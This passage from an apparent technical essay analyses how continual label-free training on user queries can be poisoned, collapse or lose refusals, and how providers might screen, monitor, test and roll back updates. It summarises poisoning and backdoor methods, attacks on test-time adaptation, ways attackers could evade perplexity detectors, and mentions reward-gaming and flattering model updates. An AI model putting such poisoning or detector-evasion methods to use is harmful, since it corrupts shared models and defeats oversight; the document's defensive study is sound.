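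Attackers with ordinary accounts were less successful but still changed the model considerably. The table gives the percentage of poisoned answers with the usual training set.

| Aim | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Open-ended questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented entities | 5 | 51–65 | Little or no effect |
| False financial news | 34 | 80.7 | Little or no effect |
| Insecure code | Not given | 53 | 60 |

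The range for invented entities comes from two forms of the attacker's query. Each multiple-choice question had only two options, so random guessing would give 50 percent. After a rise from 5 to 51 percent, the model no longer preferred the truth, but it did not necessarily believe the falsehood. The result for financial news is stronger, although the model was already choosing the false option a third of the time.

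The false facts mostly failed to spread to open-ended questions, which are closer to what people ask a chatbot. Across training sets of 1,000 to 5,000 examples, with 10 to 40 percent poisoned, the model went back to its original answers. When the researchers used 10,000 examples and poisoned half of them, it gave false answers 16 percent of the time. Insecure code spread much more easily. Hillel and colleagues suggest that training can shift a model towards something it already knows how to do more easily than it can teach the model a new claim.

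The effect also depended on the training method. The main results used KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. With DPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses, Hillel and colleagues report an effect of 11 percent on multiple-choice questions and 5 percent on open-ended ones. They call this comparable to the KTO effect, but it is much smaller.

### Whether a vote would reward the same queries

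The attack in *LLM Hypnosis* needs an attacker to approve the false responses, so we can only infer whether it would work when a model generates its own rewards. Part of it seems likely to apply there too, because the experiment shows that rewards given for unusual prompts can change answers to normal questions, and this effect depends more on how an update generalises than on who supplied the reward.

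When a majority vote sets the reward, an attacker cannot choose which responses to approve. The effect of voting can be roughly estimated from how often Hillel and colleagues' prompts produced the content the attacker wanted. GPT-5 produced it 43 percent of the time. If all its other responses agreed on the accurate answer, the falsehood would win about 22 percent of votes among eight rollouts and lose about 52 percent, with the rest tied. Just over half of these queries would therefore reinforce the accurate answer. Zephyr produced the wanted content 68 percent of the time, so under the same assumption the falsehood would win about 77 percent of votes.

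These prompts suited a loop based on ratings, and an attacker who knew about the vote would presumably write different ones. The calculation also assumes that a program can tell which responses make the same claim. Many responses containing false statements or insecure code have no short answer to compare, so a loop that trains only on short answers would not train on them.

### Numbers matter more than shares

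Heavy honest traffic may not protect a large service from a few hundred hostile queries. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) give a reason to think this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training text. The models learned a backdoor from these documents, meaning a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. In this case, they produced gibberish after a certain phrase.

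With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's training text. With 100 documents, the attack did not succeed.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful requests that contained a trigger and to refuse them otherwise. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and adding clean ones made little difference. In *LLM Hypnosis*, 100 poisoned examples about financial news were enough for a measurable effect, and the success rate was still 73 percent with 100 clean examples for each poisoned one.

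Hillel and colleagues suggest that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while clean feedback on other subjects pushes it in unrelated directions and so does not cancel them. This fits the finding by Wilson and colleagues that wrong votes do little damage when their errors are unrelated, since an attacker deliberately supplies related errors.

Dilution may work better than these experiments suggest when the attacker targets a common question. The clean data in both studies was largely unrelated to the poisoned behaviour, whereas thousands of honest users may ask a popular question every day, and training on their queries would reinforce the true answer if the model usually gets it right. Questions about a rare name or an obscure product lack this protection because few honest users ask them.

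Poisoning a label-free loop depends on how many poisoned queries reach training and earn the reward. If the provider trains on one query in a hundred, an attacker who needs 250 successes has to send at least 25,000 queries. This is only an illustration, because the figure of 250 comes from Souly and colleagues, who studied text written entirely by the attacker. Nobody knows how many successes an attacker would need when votes determine the reward.

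Capping how much each account can contribute makes the attack harder still. If the provider never trains on more than one query per account, 250 poisoned examples require 250 accounts. A daily cap is much weaker, since an account limited to ten training queries a day could contribute 250 in 25 days. The delay probably wouldn't weaken the attack much, because when Souly and colleagues spread poisoned examples more thinly over training, the total number still determined success.

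How much a cap helps therefore depends on how hard it is to open new accounts. An attacker could easily open hundreds if registration were free, but payment or identity checks would make this harder. Neither Souly and colleagues nor Hillel and colleagues tested caps, so the argument for them is based on arithmetic.

Training on later queries may also be slow to remove the poison's effects. Souly and colleagues taught a model with 6.9 billion weights to switch from English to German at a trigger, then continued training it on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened gradually, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poison.

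### When clean data strengthens the poison

Queries from honest users can even help an attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with no visible effect on their own could create a backdoor when combined with clean examples of the same kind.

In Clarke and colleagues' main experiment, Qwen3-8B was instructed to answer only in German and wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A second copy of the model, trained on these lists, never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the original model had written for other users without the German instruction. With these lists added, the trained model answered in German 72 percent of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

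The extra training steps do not explain this. Training for the same number of steps on the poisoned lists alone produced no German, and using 20 times as many poisoned lists produced at most 4 percent. With the total fixed at 30,000 lists, the effect was strongest when 30 percent were poisoned and disappeared when all were.

Clarke and colleagues explain the result with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task of listing numbers and the name Michael always occur together, so either could account for the German. Training tends to link German to the task, so the effect doesn't appear when someone asks for a short story instead. Adding clean lists for other users breaks the link between German and the task, so training links German to the name instead.

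The same thing happened with less artificial data. The training data included examples of a model gaming its grading criteria, each with a system prompt asking for it. When the model trained only on these examples, 6.7 percent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned under that prompt, about the same as before training. When they made up a fifth of the data and the rest was clean, the figure rose to 15.7 percent. It did not rise under a normal system prompt.

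Live traffic would supply this kind of contrast automatically, because most queries resemble the attacker's in format but lack the trigger. A provider that tested a suspicious batch by training a copy of the model on it alone could wrongly conclude that the batch was harmless.

The effect also has limits. In the German experiment, it required a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples. The contrast also ties the behaviour to the trigger, which hides it from tests but keeps it away from most users, so it would not help an attacker who wanted to change everyone's answers. The researchers also chose the training responses themselves and used supervised fine-tuning. In a label-free loop, the current model writes the responses, so an attacker would have to get a hidden pattern into them through queries alone.

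### Attacks through a shared image classifier

Image classifiers that adapt to unlabeled inputs offer more direct evidence that one user's inputs can change another user's results. In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) placed altered images in the same batch as other people's unaltered ones. On ImageNet-C, a standard set of distorted photographs, altering 5 percent of the batch made the classifier give a targeted unaltered image the attacker's chosen wrong label more than 92 percent of the time.

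The attacker in this experiment could read the model's weights and see the other images in the batch, which an ordinary user cannot do. Most of the effect came from the classifiers' use of batch averages, because one extreme image can change the averages applied to every other image in the batch. Language models normally don't use batch averages, so one user's queries affect other users mainly through the shared weights.

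Park, Hwang and colleagues (2024) replaced the batch average with the median in *MedBN*. They prove that a single malicious value can move an average as far as the attacker likes, while the median stays within bounds as long as fewer than half of the values are malicious. When 10 percent of each ImageNet-C batch was malicious, the change cut the success rate of targeted attacks on one method from 97.78 to 0.36 percent. Without an attack, it raised the error rate from 66.62 to 69.55 percent.

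The median defence was largely ineffective against a different attack, described by Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues (2025) in *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation*, because the attacker could prepare the images on an ordinary version of the classifier. The attack aimed to make the classifier worse for everyone else and did not need the correct labels. When 20 percent of each batch was altered, the error rate on the other images rose from about 20 to 39 percent for one method. It still reached 36 percent when the attacker knew only the original weights, not the updated ones. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) describes a more selective attack that succeeded in about 80 percent of attempts despite the median.

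Su and colleagues are more optimistic. Their attacker could see neither the live weights nor other users' images. Error under Tent still rose from about 20 to 75 percent on one benchmark, but for two methods that average the weights over time, it rose only from about 16 to at most 21 percent. A provider of a language model could serve an average of recent checkpoints, which would reduce the damage from a short attack but protect less against one that lasted weeks.

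The median could also be useful for combining updates from different accounts. If ten accounts each push a weight by +0.1 and one pushes it by −5, the average is about −0.36 and the median is +0.1. Such extreme pushes are less likely in a GRPO loop, which rescales the rewards within each group of rollouts, so an attacker would rely more on many ordinary-looking updates than on a few huge ones.

Using a median also suppresses honest minorities along with hostile ones. If only a few accounts write in Faroese, most accounts contribute little to the weights that matter for Faroese, so the median discards much of what the model could have learned from those few. The provider would gain protection, but the model would learn less from the users whose queries are already rarest in training. An attacker with enough accounts could still control most of the accounts in a small batch.

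### Screening queries before training

A provider can also try to remove poisoned queries before they reach the model. Content screens work best on openly abusive queries. The number lists in the experiment by Clarke and colleagues contained nothing objectionable, which shows that harmful training data can pass a screen that checks each example separately.

In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) simulated planted comments on pages from a large web archive to estimate how much of the text would survive the filters that developers apply to web pages. Of the pages whose planted comments survived text extraction, about 5.5 percent passed the filters, compared with 7.2 percent of pages with their natural comments. The filters removed most pages of both kinds because they test the quality of the text, not the motive for writing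 it. When the earlier stages are included, about 0.13 percent of attempts would reach the training data, so an attacker would need about 190,000 attempts to get 250 poisoned pages into it.

Removing duplicates by comparing whole documents made no difference in that study. It would probably help more with queries, since the crudest attack is to send the same one repeatedly. But Hillel and colleagues found that varying the wording did not weaken their attack. A provider would therefore have to group queries by subject and limit how many from each group enter training, but the model would then learn less from the questions people ask most.

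Rewording queries before training may remove some triggers. When Graf and colleagues had a language model rewrite poisoned web text, it removed the signal from less natural strings, such as gibberish, but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. This suggests rewording would work better against hidden backdoors than against propaganda, although the result may not hold for user queries.

Filters based on the model's own confidence look less promising. Park et al. and Rifat et al. both found that malicious images tended to make the classifier more confident, so many of them passed filters that discarded uncertain images. Majority voting has a similar weakness. If one answer to a poisoned query wins by a wide margin, the query looks like one the model can answer well, and a rule that discards close votes would keep it.

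A screen could instead look for queries that assert something the original model would classify as false. This would catch much of the material in *LLM Hypnosis*, where the attacker's prompts contained the false claims. It would also catch queries about events after the original model's training, which are among those a provider would most want its model to learn from.

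## Monitoring without correct answers

Screening incoming queries would miss some poisoned ones, and a model can also get worse while training on queries from honest users, so a provider would need to monitor the model itself. The reward, the agreement among rollouts and the model's confidence are the easiest figures to monitor because the training run already produces them. All three rise when training goes well, but they usually rise during collapse too.

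### Why agreement can rise while accuracy falls

Under majority voting, the average reward equals the share of rollouts that match the pseudo-label. If five of eight rollouts about the circular table end in 720, the average reward is 0.625. Training is designed to raise this number, so a rise shows only that the optimiser is working.

Wang and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct collapsed on AIME 2025, the share of rollouts giving the most common answer climbed to nearly 100 percent. Almost all the pseudo-labels were wrong throughout, and accuracy ended at zero.

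Training on majority votes also raises agreement faster than accuracy justifies. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024 once with majority votes and once with the true answers. Agreement grew much faster with votes and soon reached its ceiling, and accuracy levelled off at around step 125. The model scored 22.1 percent after training on votes and 62.7 percent after training on true answers. Both runs trained on the test questions, so the second figure probably includes memorised answers.

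High agreement can also be harmless. When He and colleagues trained on only 32 problems, the majority-vote reward approached 1, but the reward measured against the correct answers also stayed high. A rule that stops training at 95 percent agreement would have stopped that run as well as the bad ones.

### Entropy, length and other warning signs

Entropy has the same weakness as agreement. He et al. found that entropy fell faster when models were trained with majority voting than with true answers, but a provider without true answers can't make that comparison. Starting entropy is no guide to when a model will collapse either. In both model families they compared, the base model started with higher entropy than its fine-tuned version but collapsed sooner.

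Monitoring response length quickly catches some failures, such as very short answers under the sequence-probability reward or padding under entropy rewards. It doesn't catch the slow decline under majority voting. It can also cause false alarms. In the successful run by Zuo and colleagues, answers to the easiest problems shrank by almost three-quarters as accuracy rose.

A combination of signals may work better than any one alone. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studies agents rewarded for accurate predictions and proposes an alarm that goes off when entropy has declined, the prediction score is at least 0.95 and length has reached 95 percent of a set limit. The researchers chose the thresholds on four collapsed runs and tested the rule on three others. It detected all three collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps in advance, with at most one false alarm in eleven healthy runs.

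Three successes are weak evidence, since a rule that missed half of all collapses would still catch three in a row one time in eight. The researchers also could not predict when a given model would fail. They had expected larger models to last longer, but the 8-billion-weight model collapsed at step 65 and the 4-billion-weight model at step 85.

A model's behaviour can also change before its reward falls. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that in several agent training runs, the number of turns per task jumped about fifteen training steps before the reward collapsed. As a rule of thumb, it suggests setting an alarm for when the number of turns reaches 1.5 times its normal level. Behavioural signals are more important in a label-free loop because the reward may never fall.

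Fifteen steps may also pass quickly. At one training step per five-hour release cycle, they would take about three days. A loop that makes hundreds of updates between releases would complete them within a single cycle, so the provider would have to take these measurements during training as well as before each release.

The most direct way to detect a model that answers 0 to everything is to check how much its final answers vary across different queries. For questions with two possible answers, Ding measures this as the absolute difference between the two answers' shares. The result is 0 when the answers are evenly split and 1 when they are all the same. If 70 percent of the answers are "yes", the result is 0.4. Ding counts a run as collapsed when the result is above 0.5.

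For other questions, a provider could track how often the most common answer appears. On 500 varied numerical questions, a rise from 2 to 6 percent would be far too large to be random variation. The provider should use the same questions at every checkpoint, because the spread of answers on live traffic also changes with the topics people ask about. But this test would miss the failure in Ding's experiment where the answers stayed balanced while accuracy fell to chance.

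KL divergence from the released model measures change of any kind, including improvement. Its average can also be small when the model has changed a lot on a few queries. Suppose a provider measures it on 1,000 fixed queries and the model has changed on only ten of them, with a divergence of 2 on each. The average is only 0.02, but on those ten queries Pinsker's inequality puts no limit on how much the probability of a harmful answer could have changed. The provider should therefore check the largest values and the values for each topic as well as the overall average.

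### The window before a wrong answer takes over

Two further signals come from comparing votes on the same question over time. Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, use them to find questions on which the right answer is about to disappear from the rollouts. The match rate is the share of rollouts that give the majority answer. The flip rate is the share of recent steps on which the majority answer changed:

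$$\mathrm{FR}_i^t = \frac{1}{W}\sum_{s=t-W+1}^{t}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat y_i^{\,s} \neq \hat y_i^{\,s-1}\big].$$

Here $\hat y_i^{\,s}$ is the pseudo-label for question $i$ at step $s$, and $W$ is the number of steps considered, five by default. If the majority answer to the seating question changed twice in the last five steps, the question's flip rate is 0.4.

Lin and colleagues ran TTRL on three models with 3 to 7 billion weights and tracked each problem separately. On the MATH-500 problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended up getting wrong, the right answer won nearly 58 percent of the early votes but almost none in the last third of training. While the flip rate was high, 41.1 percent of rollouts gave the right answer. After it collapsed, only 3.3 percent did. Lin and colleagues call the early period the extinction window and found that problems rarely recovered after it ended.

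The simulations by Hwang and colleagues support this timing. In most runs with a close race between two answers, the lead changed for the last time long before either answer became dominant. A warning based on a high match rate would therefore come too late. Their formula can identify close races before training starts, in about a quarter of a second per question, but it applies only to single-token answers and does not indicate which answer is right.

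The flip rate also varies by chance. Suppose the model answers 720 in 50 percent of rollouts, 120 in 37.5 percent and 60 in the rest. Even if its weights never changed, two successive votes of eight rollouts would produce different winners about 48 percent of the time, with ties broken at random. With 64 rollouts per vote, this falls to about 24 percent. A falling flip rate means that one answer is pulling ahead, which can happen because the model is settling on the right answer.

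### TTRL-Guard

Lin and colleagues use these statistics in a method called TTRL-Guard, which changes training in three ways. One is to give less weight to a question while its majority answer is unstable. With a flip rate of 0.4 and five of eight rollouts agreeing, the default settings reduce the weight from 1 to 0.56. The weight has to apply to the loss, as it does in their combined objective, because GRPO's rescaling would cancel a weight applied only to the rewards.

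TTRL-Guard also protects minority answers while the flip rate is above 0.3. Any answer with at least a quarter of the votes, right or wrong, receives a small reward in a second loss, which makes up at most 30 percent of the total. In the 5/3 split, if both losses use GRPO's normalised advantages and the second makes up the full 30 percent, the push towards 720 and away from 120 falls to 40 percent of its usual strength.

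The third change applies to questions that once had a high flip rate but now have an average match rate above 0.5. TTRL-Guard skips each of these with 70 percent probability, up to a quarter of the problems per step. Skipping a question prevents further damage if the winning answer is wrong, but also useful learning if it is right.

The table gives average accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

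| Model | Before training | TTRL | TTRL-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 29.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.7 |

The largest relative gain was on AIME 2025, where the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 24.1 percent instead of 15.6. The difference is two or three problems out of 30, although the scores are averages over five runs. TTRL-Guard made training steps 3.8 percent slower for the Llama model but 29.3 percent faster for this Qwen model, because skipped questions need no update.

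Lin and colleagues also argue that average scores hide a lot of damage. Across three models and two benchmarks, TTRL substantially lowered accuracy on 21.6 percent of problems, while the models learned only 0.7 percent of problems. Part of this gap comes from the definitions. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50 percent or more and falls by more than 20 points, but as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15 percent to at least 50.

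Some of the figures are also hard to reconcile. For the Llama model on MATH-500, Lin and colleagues report that accuracy fell on 60.2 percent of problems under TTRL, by an average of 63 points on the worst-affected ones, and that most of the rest were wrong throughout. By these figures, the model could have been right on no more than about a third of the problems after training, yet they report a score of 52.1 percent. The score may come from an earlier checkpoint, but they do not explain the difference. With TTRL-Guard, the share of problems that got worse fell from 60.2 to 28.0 percent, but the size of that improvement is in doubt for the same reason.

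The method would be difficult to use on live traffic because measuring the flip rate requires asking the same question at every step, and most user queries arrive only once. A provider could instead put a fixed set of questions to each checkpoint without training on them. This would show whether answers were shifting or settling, but it would not protect individual user queries. The thresholds would also need adjusting. Lin and colleagues say that settings that work well on one dataset can do harm on another, and that the method works best when the model starts out right 30 to 70 percent of the time. A provider would need known answers to check whether its settings suited its data and whether its model started in that range.

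### A trial run to the point of collapse

Before starting a live loop, a provider could train a copy of the model until it fails. He et al. did this with majority voting when they compared seven models. They define the Model Collapse Step as the training step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1 percent.

It is meant to help developers choose a base model for ordinary reinforcement learning. It predicted the gains from training on true answers better than a common alternative, which compares a model's success over many attempts with its success on one. Testing all seven took 1.19 billion tokens, while full training runs took 6.66 billion.

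The measure requires an answer key, although He and colleagues state that it needs no true answers. Training needs none, because the rewards come from votes. But the measure depends on finding the step at which the share of correct rewards falls below 1 percent, and a reward counts as correct only if it matches the one the true answer would have produced. Agreement among the votes could not replace the answer key, because it also approaches 100 percent in healthy runs on small problem sets.

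A provider could still run the trial on problems with known answers that resemble its traffic. This would help it compare candidate models, whose ranking stayed fairly stable when He and colleagues changed the training settings. It would not show how many live updates are safe, because the number of steps before collapse depended heavily on those settings. The 1 percent threshold would also trigger an alarm far too late. By the time almost every reward is wrong, nearly all rollouts agree on wrong answers and the model is useless.

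### Why more votes cannot reveal a shared mistake

Wang and colleagues give a general reason why monitoring needs outside information. They consider a question with two possible answers, which the model gets right with probability $\rho$. If $m$ rollouts vote, the probability that the winner differs from the model's more probable answer is at most

$$e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}.$$

If the model is right 70 percent of the time, a pseudo-label based on 64 votes is right at least 99.4 percent of the time, but if the model is right only 30 percent of the time, the pseudo-label is wrong at least 99.4 percent of the time. Extra votes make the result more stable in both cases.

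The two cases also have the same flip rate and the same entropy of final answers, and about 70 percent of rollouts agree in each. Any statistic that depends only on how often each answer appears therefore cannot distinguish them. Wang and colleagues conclude that this kind of error, a bias in the model's whole answer distribution, generally cannot be identified without external supervision. The wording of the responses might contain other clues, but finding out which clues are reliable would require known answers.

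The paper's method, PC-Dr.DPO, therefore addresses only the error that comes from having too few votes. It pairs rollouts that give the chosen answer with rollouts that do not, and trains the model to prefer the first kind. When agreement on a question is low, it concentrates on pairs the model already ranks in that order. Those pairs require little change, so the update tends to be smaller.

PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the best of three other label-free methods in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. Two of the 24 were ties on AIME 2025 in which every method collapsed. Using the votes more cautiously could not help there because nearly all of them were wrong. PC-Dr.DPO's advantage was largest on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, where it raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score from 53.6 percent to 64.7 percent, while TTRL lowered it to 46.0 percent.

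### How large a refusal test has to be

The outside information can come from a fixed test set with known answers, from tests of refusals, and from people who check samples of real traffic. Each has to be large enough to reveal the changes that matter. Suppose the attack success rate on harmful requests rises from 1 to 2 percent. For an 80 percent chance of detecting this at the 5 percent significance level, the number of requests per checkpoint is roughly

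$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[0.01(0.99)+0.02(0.98)\big]}{(0.02-0.01)^2} \approx 2{,}300.$$

The values 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the significance level and the chance of detection. With only 400 requests, the number in HarmBench, the chance of detecting the rise is about one in five.

If both checkpoints answer the same requests, the provider can compare their responses request by request. In the best case, where 1 percent of requests change from refused to answered and none change back, about 800 requests are enough to detect the change. Small losses of accuracy are harder to detect. Detecting a fall from 80 to 78 percent takes about 6,500 questions per checkpoint if each checkpoint answers different questions.

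A refusal test also needs harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. Automated safety judges can also mistake meaningless output for harmful output. In *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) gave a judge 50 meaningless responses with no harmful content, and it marked all of them as unsafe. Adding them to 300 ordinary examples reduced the judge's accuracy from 91 to 78 percent. A separate check for meaningless responses raised it to 92.3 percent. Without such a check, a provider could conclude that a collapsing model had become more harmful.

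### A faster test with private harmful text

Antonelli and colleagues also propose a test that requires no new responses. It uses perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is under the model. The provider keeps a private set of 100 harmful questions, each with the first 10 to 20 tokens of a compliant answer. If an update lowers the perplexity of these openings, the model has become more likely to begin such an answer.

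For each question $i$, the detector calculates the fall in perplexity, $D_i$, between the old and new weights. It then divides the average fall by the standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar D}{s_D}.$$

The provider rejects an update when $d$ exceeds a threshold chosen for that model. If the average fall is 3 and the standard deviation is 4, $d$ is 0.75. The provider would then reject the update for Llama3 8B, which has a threshold of 0.56, but not for the smallest Qwen model, which has a threshold of 0.91.

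The researchers tested four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, using updates on harmful and harmless examples. They set the detector's thresholds on half of the updates and tested them on the other half. The detector caught every harmful update and falsely flagged at most 2 percent of the harmless ones. Each model had only about 50 test updates of each kind, so the result is also consistent with a true detection rate of 95 percent.

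Antonelli and colleagues warn that the detector assumes the attacker does not know the private text. An attacker who learned or guessed it, or who limited the change on similar public text, could probably avoid detection. They leave stronger detectors and attacks designed to defeat the detector to future work. Their experiment took its harmful questions from a public benchmark, which a real provider should avoid using.

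The experiment also covered temporary, supervised updates for one request at a time. A persistent update combines many users' queries, so the provider could tell from a high $d$ that something had changed, but not whose query caused it. In a live loop, the detector might still catch the gradual loss of refusals that Khattar and colleagues saw after training on harmless instructions. The provider would have to compare each checkpoint with the originally released model, since many small changes could each stay below the threshold.

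### False alarms at thirty-four checkpoints a week

A five-hour cycle produces about 34 checkpoints a week. If the provider runs one test on each, with a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, it should expect 1.7 false alarms a week and has an 83 percent chance of at least one. With 20 separate tests per checkpoint, it should expect 34 a week, and staff who have to investigate that many are likely to start ignoring them.

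The provider can reduce false alarms by requiring stronger evidence from each test. With one test per checkpoint, a significance level of about 0.15 percent per test keeps the chance of any false alarm in a week at 5 percent. Detecting the rise from 1 to 2 percent then takes about 4,800 requests instead of 2,300.

Comparing each checkpoint only with the one before it would miss slow changes. If the attack success rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per checkpoint, it doubles from 1 to 2 percent in about two days, but no single step is large enough to detect. Comparing checkpoints with the released model would show the total increase.

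Another approach is to use sequential tests, which accumulate evidence over time and limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole stream. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) describes a label-free alarm of this kind for models that keep adapting. It detected both harmful shifts in the data and collapse, and took not much longer than an alarm that uses labels. But the limit on false alarms depends on an assumption about how the label-free signal relates to the real error, and checking that assumption requires labeled data. The researchers also caution that the delays may be too long where late detection is harmful.

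### How a test set wears out

A test becomes less informative when the provider uses its results to choose which checkpoints to keep. Suppose 34 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 80 percent and their errors are unrelated. On a test of 1,000 questions, the highest score will average between 82 and 83 percent, purely by luck. If the provider continues training from that checkpoint, it has selected a model that happens to suit those questions. Repeating this every week widens the gap between the test score and real performance, even if no test question enters the training data.

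*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the number of questions needed. To measure $T$ models to within $\varepsilon$ of their true accuracy, with a probability of at least $1-\delta$ that all the measurements hold, a test set needs

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(2T/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

questions, provided that no result affects a later model. If results do affect later models, the simplest remedy is a new test set each time, which multiplies the total by $T$. The table shows what this means for $\varepsilon$ of 2 percentage points and $\delta$ of 5 percent.

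| Use of the test set in one week | Questions with known answers |
|---|---|
| One checkpoint, tested once | 4,600 |
| 34 checkpoints, with no effect on later ones | 9,000 |
| 34 checkpoints, with only pass or fail affecting later ones | 34,000 |
| 34 checkpoints, with new questions each time | 307,000 |

*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) shows that guarantees are possible when the test results have a short description, and the third row uses this idea. Thirty-four pass-or-fail results can occur in only $2^{34}$ combinations, and a test set of about 34,000 questions covers them all. If the provider also replaces the test set after the first failure, 9,000 questions are enough, because every earlier result was a pass. These formulas cover the worst case, and most providers could use fewer questions.

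The 2015 paper also introduces the reusable holdout, an algorithm for safely reusing a test set. As *The Generic Holdout* (2018) explains, the algorithm compares a result on working data with the result on the private test set. If the two are similar, it reports the working-data result, which reveals almost nothing about the private questions. If they differ, it reports the test-set result with noise added, which uses up some of the protection. The number of misleading results it can handle grows with the square of the test set's size.

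The data in a label-free loop has no known answers, so the provider would need two sets of questions with answers. It could use one for frequent checks and keep the other to confirm the results.

### Checking samples of real traffic

A fixed test set gradually becomes less like what users ask. It has no questions about new products or recent events, and it may leave out entire kinds of use. A provider therefore also needs people to check random samples of real answers. If 10 percent of answers are wrong, checking 400 of them measures the error rate to within about 3 percentage points.

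Reviewers must read more conversations to find rarer faults. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example, they need to read about 150 conversations if the fault affects 2 percent of them, and about 3,000 if it affects one in a thousand. They also have to recognise the fault, and an error in a legal or medical answer may be obvious only to a specialist.

Label-free signals can help the provider decide which answers to check. Reviewers could concentrate on queries where the current checkpoint and the released model usually give different answers, and judge which is right. That would show, with fairly little reviewing, whether training was improving the answers it changed. Some of the sample should still be random, because both models may give the same wrong answer.

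## Isolation, release checks and rollback

Reviewers and test sets can show that a checkpoint is worse than earlier ones, but people may already be using it by then. The harm depends on who receives each update, how gradually the provider releases new checkpoints, and whether it can restore everything the faulty checkpoint affected.

### Who receives an update

The table compares four ways to handle what the model learns.

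| What happens to the update | Learning the provider gives up | People a bad update can reach | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded after each request | Everything | The person who made the request | Nothing remains in the weights |
| Kept in one adapter per customer | Lessons from other customers | That customer's staff | Delete the adapter |
| Kept in one adapter for everyone | Little or nothing | Everyone | Unload the adapter |
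| Kept in the shared weights | Nothing | Everyone | Load an earlier checkpoint |

Discarding every update protects other users best but wastes the most computation. A provider using TTRL would sample 64 responses for one request, train on them and then discard the result. Discarding updates also doesn't protect the user who made the request, since even the single-session updates in *Adaptation or Poisoning?* made models more likely to answer harmful requests.

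An adapter keeps the learning in a removable part. The most common type, LoRA, leaves a weight matrix $W_0$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin matrices have rank 16, the adapter needs 131,072 numbers for this matrix, compared with about 16.8 million in $W_0$. That is small enough for a provider to store one adapter for each of thousands of customers. Training never changes $W_0$, so deleting $BA$ restores the original model exactly.

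The drawback of separate adapters is that customers cannot benefit from one another's queries. Suppose a question about a new tax form comes up once a month at each of 1,000 accounting firms. A shared model would receive it about 33 times a day, compared with 12 times a year for each firm's adapter.

Giving each firm a separate adapter limits how far a fault spreads but may make faults more likely. Each person has more influence over the adapter. In a firm of 20, one employee supplies about 5 percent of the training queries, a share that few attackers could reach on a large public service. The firm's queries also resemble one another, so errors in the pseudo-labels are more likely to push the adapter in the same direction.

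An update can be removable and still be shared by all users. Fallah and colleagues keep everything their model learns in a single adapter, which a commercial version could serve to every user. The provider could unload the adapter in one step, but would also lose all the useful learning in it. Cursor adjusts all of Composer's weights, so it would have to return to an earlier checkpoint to undo an update.

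### Releasing a checkpoint in stages

Before a release, a provider can run offline tests, as Cursor does in every cycle. These tests don't harm users, but they cover only faults that somebody expected, and OpenAI's flattering GPT-4o update passed the company's own offline tests.

In a shadow run, the new checkpoint answers copies of live queries while users see only the current model's answers. This shows how the checkpoint handles today's topics and where its answers differ, but not how people would react to them. An agent in a shadow run must not send emails or delete files, so the provider can compare little beyond its first few actions. Shadow runs add a modest amount of computation. For a service with 10 million queries a day, shadowing 1 percent means generating 100,000 extra answers, while training on 10,000 queries with 64 rollouts each means generating 640,000.

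The provider can then serve the checkpoint to a small share of users. Suppose 1 percent of answers normally lead to a complaint and the new checkpoint raises this to 1.1 percent. If the comparison group is much larger, an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise at the 5 percent significance level takes about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.011)(0.989)}{(0.001)^2} \approx 85{,}000$$

answers from the new checkpoint. At 1 percent of traffic, that takes about 20 hours, and a five-hour loop will have made four more checkpoints by then. The real wait would be longer, because several complaints may come from the same annoyed person.

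A provider can resolve this by releasing less often than it trains. A label-free loop can train continuously and release once a week, which would not suit Cursor because its method depends on fresh reactions. In this respect, a label-free loop is easier to run safely than one based on reactions. But more changes accumulate before anyone outside the company uses the model, so the offline tests have to run between releases as well.

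### A group on a frozen model

Some users could stay on the original model for months. Comparing their experience with everyone else's shows whether the updates have helped and can separate changes in the model from changes in what people ask.

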